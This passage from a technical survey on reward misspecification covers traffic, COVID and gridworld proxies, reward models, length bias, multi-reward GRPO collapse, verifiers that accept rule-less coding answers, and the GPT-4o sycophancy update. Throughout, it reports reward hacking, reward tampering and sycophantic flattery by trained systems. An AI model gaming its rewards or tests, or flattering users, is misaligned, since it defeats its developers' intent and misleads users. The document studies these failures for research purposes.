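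Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators and on a tomato-watering gridworld, with three training runs per method. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four environments, and the method matched or beat every competitor within the available number of preferences. After two rounds it was already ahead in every environment except traffic, where it tied with a method that learns a reward from scratch. Two rounds used 722 preferences in traffic and 12,482 in COVID, all simulated from the true reward. Much longer training on the repaired reward did not reduce performance in traffic or COVID, but performance in the glucose task eventually declined.

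The traffic, COVID and glucose proxies all resemble ones that Pan and colleagues labelled ontological, and the tomato task involves a misleading observation. None of the environments includes a scope error or a proxy with the right terms but poorly chosen nonzero weights, so these results do not show that the method works equally well for every type.

The direction of the error did seem to matter. The extra terms suit "optimistic" proxies, which never give less reward than the true reward and so need only downward corrections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a tomato proxy that penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. The method still came close to the best possible performance and beat the other repair methods, but it needed more preferences than with an optimistic proxy. Misweightings, ontological mismatches and scope errors can each be optimistic or pessimistic.

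The types are more useful to a designer who repairs a reward by hand. A misweighting needs a different weight, an ontological mismatch needs a different measure, and a scope error needs wider coverage. Changing a weight requires no new data, while wider coverage may mean installing monitors on every street. This difference suggests a less arbitrary feature list, made up of the quantities the designer already records. An error is then a misweighting if new weights on those quantities can fix it. Otherwise, the designer has to start recording something new.

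A single label can still lead a designer to the wrong repair. A designer who treated the near-merge proxy purely as a scope error would extend monitoring to the whole road, which would produce the whole-road velocity proxy, under which Pan and colleagues' larger agents stopped on the ramp. The designer also has to change the measure. For the COVID proxy, the label "ontological" suggests replacing a measure, but the repair is to add a term. A separate category for omitted terms would be more useful there.

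### When leaving out a term does harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources, every attribute is good for the principal (the person the agent works for) and has a lowest possible value. The agent maximises a proxy that includes only some attributes and rises with each of them. They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. This can do the principal little harm if that value is still high.

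Two further conditions together guarantee a large loss. First, for any level of utility, the set of achievable states that reach this level must be bounded and include its boundary. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further improvement in an attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it uses, along with some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When the first condition holds, complete optimisation of the proxy pushes utility below any chosen level for which the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

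Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the agent shifts resources evenly:

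| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The omission helps at first because revenue and engagement need the most improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource. They prove that a proxy containing the most sensitive attributes raises utility for small enough changes, as long as the agent does not waste resources. At the midpoint all four attributes are equally sensitive, and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer could then stop the agent or write a new proxy. An agent that held diversity and well-being fixed could not do this kind of damage, but it is hard to make an agent preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

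The model only partly fits the experiments. The COVID simulator has just five stages of restrictions, which limits the harm from ignoring political cost. In Riverraid, survival and score do not compete in the way the model assumes.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test that does not depend on resource limits. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies as equal when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

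Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy omits the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the robot may neglect the kitchen but can never increase its proxy reward by a change that lowers its true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward.

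The same test applies to wrong weights. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is unhackable but becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2. The proxy then gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot choosing its rooms without any randomness. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent can use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them treats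 all policies as equal. With any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

This result shows that reward hacking is possible for almost every imperfect proxy, but not how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when limited optimisation of a hackable proxy is safe.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

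A designer can include every goal and still go wrong by also rewarding steps towards it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that mix the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward that someone in that state can expect. In their definition, the proxy is equivalent, up to scaling and a constant, to

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

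where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of mixing.

Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of $M$ and returns it to the common state. Let $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=100$, and suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal.

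| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The agent stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome. Any reward above 0.99 there would have the same effect, so a bonus of just under 1 percent of the goal reward is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any minimum degree of mixing, this happens when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar problems wherever agents cannot visit rewarding states often and can easily stay in valuable states that give no reward.

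They cite an Atari agent trained on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw something similar in the tomato gridworld. After 1,800 preferences, a reward function learned from scratch rewarded every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it, so the agent stayed at a single tomato.

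If a reward is written as a list of every state with its weight, a bonus for an intermediate state is a wrong weight. But this doesn't explain why the designer got it wrong. The designer correctly believed that the intermediate state leads to the goal, and the mistake was to put that belief into the reward.

### Invalid task specifications

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for a small gridworld. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

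Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task properly in at least one layout. Booth and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants ranking the four conditions by how good they seemed, without considering how rewards accumulate. Eighty-three percent of participants ranked conditions this way, and only 30 percent mentioned accumulation.

One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink, which earns 0.3 per step. In a rough calculation with food and water nine steps apart, an agent that goes back and forth eats for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, earning 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking to the water and earns at most 2.7 returning to the food. Its total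 is at most 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The participant had rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, which is only a means of being able to eat.

The layout also affects whether a reward works. For 25 of the 30 rewards, the best policy did the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but this fell to 14 when they were in opposite corners. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is the same in both layouts, so the type of error cannot explain why it does harm in only one of them. However, these results come from a single gridworld, and the participants had only one hour.

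Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well with one learning algorithm can fail with another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over all of training, agents using it were fed for an average of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps at 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. The proxy and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the reward interacts with the learner.

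### Corrupted sensors

The reward formula can be right while its input is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), with a model that separates the uncorrupted reward from the one the agent observes. In the tomato gridworld, for instance, a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so an agent that maximises the observed reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The designer needs a better way of checking the tomatoes, since changing the weights on the observed ones would not help.

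Someone could still classify this as an ontological mismatch, with "looks watered" as a poor measure of "is watered". Skalse and colleagues note that the corrupted and uncorrupted rewards correspond exactly to a proxy and a true reward. They treat reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, as a special case of reward hacking. In principle, a reward function could penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects, so whether an error counts as a bad formula or a bad sensor depends on what the state description includes. None of Pan and colleagues' proxies relies on a sensor that the agent can mislead.

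### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), sort failures by how optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. Their four variants can be compared with cases from the experiments:

| Variant | How the link breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe part of their height to chance or error | A policy picked for its best average over five noisy runs will probably do worse later |
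| Extremal | Optimisation leads to unusual states where the familiar relationship fails | A car stands still on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do |
| Causal | Acting on the measure does not affect the goal | The sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered |
| Adversarial | Other agents exploit the measure for goals of their own | None, since the other drivers in the traffic simulator follow a fixed model |

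The same variant can result from different types of misspecification. The ramp example comes from an ontological mismatch, but a scope error could also lead an agent into unusual states, such as traffic jams just outside the monitored area. Random noise in the measurements is enough to cause regressional failure, even if the reward formula has no systematic error.

The variants also suggest different precautions. If the danger is that the proxy fails in unusual states, a designer can penalise the agent for departing from familiar behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, without knowing whether the proxy has a wrong weight, a wrong measure or too small a scope. This does little against regressional failure, for which fresh test runs of the chosen policy would help more.

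## Language-model rewards learned from preferences or combined from several scores

Every proxy in the traffic, COVID, glucose and Atari experiments is a written formula. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so language-model developers usually train a network on people's choices and use its output as the reward. They often add other scores, for correctness, length or user ratings. The three types of misspecification were defined for written formulas, and they fit a sum of explicit scores much better than they fit a learned reward.

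### How a reward model is trained and used

Annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

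$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response that scores two points higher than another should win 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The language model then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy $\pi$ close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so training maximises

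$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used $\beta=0.02$ in one experiment. With that value, if two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy makes it 148 times as likely as the other. Training rarely gets that far, but small errors in the score can still have large effects.

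The penalty also makes the size of the rewards matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, whereas in a plain weighted sum, doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

Many reward models end in a weighted sum. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) write the score as $\hat r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the list of numbers the network uses to encode the prompt and response. This formula resembles the notation for misweighting, except that training produces the features in $h$ as well as the weights, and no feature is labelled "accuracy" or "length".

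The claim that a reward model is misweighted is therefore a hypothesis about what it has learned, and the preference data may not be enough to test it. Suppose that in every comparison the preferred answer contains one more correct fact and is 100 words longer. A reward model that gives two points per fact and nothing for length predicts the same choices as one that gives nothing per fact and two points per 100 words, or any mixture of the two. Lamparth and colleagues note that this underdetermination does not depend on sample size, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish these models.

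Liu and colleagues tested reward models with 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one with a deliberate flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The rest came from an existing benchmark. Eight reward models gave the good response the higher score in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of the test pairs. Results were much worse for particular flaws. When the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21 percent of pairs, while the best model did so in 77 percent.

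They then changed only the weights $w$. For each reward model, they took the pairs it had ranked wrongly, found the direction in which the features $h$ shift from the good response to the flawed one, and subtracted that direction from $w$. On the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the good response scored higher rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. If an error counts as a misweighting when new weights on existing quantities can fix it, many of these errors were misweightings. However, the quantities here are internal features that the network learned, and a designer could not have listed them beforehand.

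### Length bias and its correction

Length is the best-known feature that reward models are suspected of overweighting. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises supporting evidence from Singhal and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought to chat models.

That interpretation doesn't hold for every model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school maths problems before and after removing a length-related direction from each model. It measured how often they picked the correct answer when that answer was concise and when it was verbose.

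| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Verbose correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was long, and the other two models did better when it was short. The correction helped those two but left DeBERTa slightly below chance in both columns, which suggests that DeBERTa had done well on long correct answers mostly because it gave longer answers higher scores. Lowering the weight on length removed that bias but did not enable the model to recognise correct answers.

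Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of correcting for response length during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score of a published reward model minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in the response. They ran four seeds at each of three values of $\lambda$.

| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
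|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Adding a length penalty to the reward made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less often right. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF itself. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up tokens, and that reward models tend to score confident wording well. The penalty was meant to correct a misweighted reward but was itself misspecified. The experiment used only one small language model and one reward model, so it cannot show how common this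 problem is.

They also prove a result relevant to whether type can predict harm, using four cases that share the same true reward, proxy, correction and test data and differ only in the starting model. The correction works cleanly in the first case, works but strengthens a different bias in the second, strengthens a different bias without raising true reward in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. Any classification that compares the proxy with the true reward must put all four cases in the same type. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough about the trained policies to certify a clean success.

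### Rewards that add up explicit scores

Misweighting fits better when developers combine separate scores and choose the weights themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a reward for a tool-using agent with one term for correctness and four for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The combined reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but points for looking like a good agent were often easier to earn than the point for a correct answer.

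In a controlled experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 on hard maths problems with GRPO, rewarding a correct final answer and one other property. The second reward went to responses under 200 tokens in one setting and to negative final answers in the other. Rewarding negative answers is an artificial flaw, since only about 5 percent of the problems have them. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

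| Reward in training | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Second reward only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

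With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing nine-token responses containing only a guess. A 0.9 to 0.1 weighting prevented collapse only for the larger model in the negative-answer setting. For the smaller model in that setting, Li and colleagues tried several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the second reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and 2 to 3 percent correct, compared with 31 percent after training on correctness alone.

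Training in these runs failed to reach the better model, even though the weighted reward favored it. With weights of 0.9 on correct answers and 0.1 on negative answers, a model that is right 31 percent of the time and gives negative answers 3.6 percent of the time earns an average of 0.28, while the collapsed model earns about 0.13. The reward would rank the two models correctly for any weight on negative answers below about 0.225, so the collapse is not a case of misweighting, although it looks like one with a dangerous threshold below 0.1.

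The cause lies in how GRPO uses the reward. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight responses to a hard problem, none of them correct and one of them negative. The negative answer earns $w$ and the others earn 0, so its standardised reward is

$$\frac{w-w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8}=\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels on problems that the model cannot yet solve, so a weight of 0.1 pushes it towards negative answers as hard as a weight of 0.5 would. This may also be why the larger model survived, since it solves more problems and so produces fewer groups without a correct answer. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the larger networks were usually the ones that lost true reward.

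Li and colleagues' remedy gives the second reward, for brevity, only to correct answers. A correct short answer receives 1, a correct long one 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Responses were 33 to 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone, but the share of problems solved was three to five percentage points lower. The reward uses the same features as before, but no weighted sum of them could reproduce it, because any sum that rewards brevity also rewards short wrong answers.

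In a similar study, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to accuracy, correct formatting and length control. Training lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 55.9 to 37.5 percent. When accuracy had twice the weight of each of the other two terms, the trained model reached only 45.9 percent. When the weights shifted during training towards whichever score was lagging, it reached 60.7 percent.

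The same equal weights were much less harmful in other conditions. With PPO instead of GRPO, accuracy after training was 54.3 percent, although the model learned the required format far less well. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5 to 15.9 percent under GRPO. Equal weights also caused little imbalance when the three scores were a reward model's ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Yuan and colleagues evaluated that last setting with the same reward model they had used in training, so their results cannot show whether the responses got better.

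Giving one aspect of quality more weight in the reward can make a model do worse on that aspect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared equal weights on three aspects of quality with versions that gave one aspect three times the weight of the others. For a Llama model, equal weights did better on every aspect, including the one given extra weight. For a Qwen model, the unequal weights had part of the intended effect but also had side effects.

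### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The best-known failure in a released product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

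OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals and writes that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes "in aggregate" weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

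Adding a term to a reward can weaken the influence of another term even if the other term's weight doesn't change. If the main signal gives a candid reply 3 points and a flattering one 2, the candid reply scores higher. If a second signal is added that gives the flattering reply 1 point and the candid reply none, the flattering reply scores higher as soon as the new signal's weight exceeds 1. On this reading, the case is a misweighting, because user approval belongs in the true reward but was given too much weight. OpenAI lists whether users like the answers among the things it wants, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety.

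There is little evidence for that reading. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that each change "may have played a part", and publishes neither the weights nor an experiment that removes one change at a time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", which goes further than OpenAI's account.

The other two types fit as well. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply, not whether the reply was useful or true, so using it as a measure of quality is an ontological mismatch. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve over time. That describes a scope error in which the monitored period is a single reply. A misweighted term would suggest giving ratings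 a smaller weight, an ontological mismatch would suggest finding a better measure than ratings, and a scope error would suggest collecting ratings after weeks of use. OpenAI restored the old model, which does not show which of these repairs would have worked.

The pre-release tests had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

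### Approval, quality and coverage

The mismatch between approval and quality can arise in any reward model trained on preferences, not just those trained on thumbs ratings, because the model learns what annotators chose. If annotators tend to choose confident answers over carefully qualified ones, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward confidence rather than quality. This part of the error is an ontological mismatch, and more data from the same annotators will not remove it.

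A second error arises when the reward model's scores depart from the annotators' preferences. It resembles a scope error but is a failure of generalisation. Suppose that the comparisons cover cooking and travel but not medicine. The reward's definition doesn't exclude medicine, and the reward model still scores medical answers by extrapolating from cooking and travel. Those scores may be accurate, useless or misleading. In the traffic example, by contrast, the highway monitor records nothing on the side streets, so delays there count for zero. Even covering every topic may not prevent errors of generalisation, because training changes the responses that the reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation leads to, not just where it has labels. An earlier workshop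 survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, lists reward misgeneralisation as a separate category.

One recent experiment comes close to testing coverage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller proxies on comparisons it labelled. Every training set had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts and the largest, with 300,000, covered a thousand. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

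Training on more prompts and comparisons helped, but with diminishing returns. The highest true reward that a proxy could deliver grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about a fifth less than going from 600 to 6,000. The number of prompts and the number of comparisons rose together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering more prompts. An experiment that varied the number of prompts while keeping the number of comparisons fixed could measure this.

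### Smooth curves and sudden collapses

The classic study of what happens when training pushes too hard on a reward model is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They too used a large reward model as the true reward. As optimisation took the policy further from its starting point, true reward rose, levelled off and then declined, while the proxy's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for picking the best of $n$ responses followed

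$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now constants fitted to the data. This is a parabola with its peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and it has no break anywhere. They fitted a similarly smooth curve to models trained with PPO.

*RePO* (2025) found that a curve of this kind also describes win rates, as judged by GPT-4, when developers train a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate, which is consistent with the weaker penalty having let training run past the peak. When developers collect new preferences on the trained model and repeat the process, the decline after the peak shrinks with each round, but according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the improvements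 begin to level off after three rounds and the decline never disappears entirely.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for three patterns besides a rise followed by a decline: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. For example, if a proxy exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every response, it still ranks the responses correctly, so using it to choose among them does no harm.

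Part of the smoothness comes from the method. If the proxy picks the best of 100 responses and we add one more, the choice changes only if the new response scores highest, which happens once in 101 times. Average true reward therefore cannot jump, whatever is wrong with the proxy. Aouad and colleagues' second method also rules out jumps, because it gradually shifts probability towards high-scoring responses in a fixed pool. The smooth PPO curves are better evidence against a sharp transition, because a policy in training can change its behaviour abruptly.

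A combined reward can rise while accuracy falls. In Yuan and colleagues' run with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. All of the gain came from the format and length terms, as the model switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. This fits what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, though they compared networks of different sizes and this change happened within a single run.

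The combined-reward experiments differ from the reward-model studies in their tasks, training algorithms and measures of optimisation, and their true reward is a yes-or-no check on the answer instead of a continuous score. These differences, rather than the type of misspecification, could explain why explicit misweightings failed suddenly and learned rewards failed gradually. None of these studies plots separate curves for the three types. Researchers could do so with the usual set-up, in which a large reward model serves as the true reward. They would train one proxy on labels that overcount a single attribute, a second on labels from a different measure of quality and a third on a narrow range of prompts, and then optimise the same language model against each.

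## Language-model training scored by tests, rules and graders

For maths problems and computer programs, developers can often replace a learned reward model with written rules. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each answer goes to a verifier, usually a short program that compares the final number with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. An answer typically earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An algorithm such as GRPO then trains the model on these scores.

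A verifier like this can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that unit tests rarely cover everything and that rule-based checkers sometimes reject correct answers because of their formatting.

Developers also use a second language model as the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward then inherits the grader's blind spots. A grader's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Huang and colleagues, cited by Egashira and colleagues, found that model-based graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset but easier to exploit, and that models trained against them ended up worse.

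### A coding example

Suppose a language model has to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The verifier tests the function on 2023, 2024 and 2025, and gives a reward of 1 if all three answers are correct.

| Program's rule | Passes the three tests | Passes an added test for 1900 | Years correct, 1 to 2400 |
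|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Yes | Yes | 2,400 |
| Every fourth year is a leap year | Yes | No | 2,382 |
| Only 2024 is a leap year | Yes | Yes | 1,819 |

All three programs earn the full reward. If the designers care about every year from 1 to 2400, this is a scope error, because the verifier checks the right thing on only three of them. Let $c_x$ be 1 if the program is right about year $x$ and 0 otherwise. Since a program has to pass every test, the sums in the earlier definition of a scope error become products:

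$$R=\prod_{x\in D}c_x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde R=\prod_{x\in S}c_x,\qquad S\subset D$$

Wider test coverage does not always improve the ranking of imperfect programs. If a test for 1900 is added, the program that is wrong about 18 years fails, but the one that is wrong about 581 years still passes.

Designers may also expect "correct code" to work from a rule and be readable to other programmers, as well as produce correct outputs. A program that stored 2,400 answers would pass a test of every year without using a rule, so more tests would not help. In that case, the error is an ontological mismatch, because passing tests is a different measure of the quality designers want.

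The original three-test reward can take either label. It is a scope error if correctness means giving the right output for each year, and an ontological mismatch if correctness is a property of the whole program and passing some tests is only a proxy for it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a real case with the same ambiguity, reported by Helff and colleagues. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but after training they often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule. The verifier accepted this because it checked only those examples. Testing answers on new examples would address the flaw as a scope error, while requiring a stated rule would address it as an ontological mismatch.

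A bonus for format can be weighted too heavily. Suppose the designers value a passing solution at 1 and a tidy written explanation at 0.05. On hard problems, the model's code passes 40 percent of the time without an explanation but only 25 percent with one, because the explanation uses up part of the length limit. The true reward then averages 0.40 without explanations and 0.30 with them. If the proxy gives more than 0.15 for an explanation, the model scores higher by including explanations than by omitting them.

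Training rewards often include a term for format. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a training reward that combines the result of an exploitable test with a bonus for a properly marked reasoning section. The researchers used a stricter evaluator only for auditing.

An oversized bonus does not always change which answer scores highest. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 for code that passes the tests. Passing code must also compile, so it would still score highest even if the compilation bonus were 5 points. Like the reward for negative answers in the maths experiments, the bonus could still influence training on problems where no attempt passes.

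Rules for scoring ordinary writing tend to omit more. A program can confirm that a reply has three paragraphs and fewer than 200 words, but not that it fulfils the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that other researchers have added a learned reward model or a language model that checks whether the reply follows the user's intent. Both take extra memory and computing time. The original error is an omitted term. As with the COVID proxy, none of the three definitions describes it well.

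### Rewards that researchers misspecify on purpose

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studies reward hacking under controlled conditions, using a true reward and a misspecified reward written for each of three tasks.

| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | 1 if the response is within the limit | 1 if it exceeds the limit | Misweighting, with the sign reversed |
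| Score two responses that people like equally | Highest for an even split | Highest for giving 0.9 to the response from a Gemini model | Ontological mismatch, loosely |
| Solve a coding problem | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing between one and nine | Scope error, loosely |

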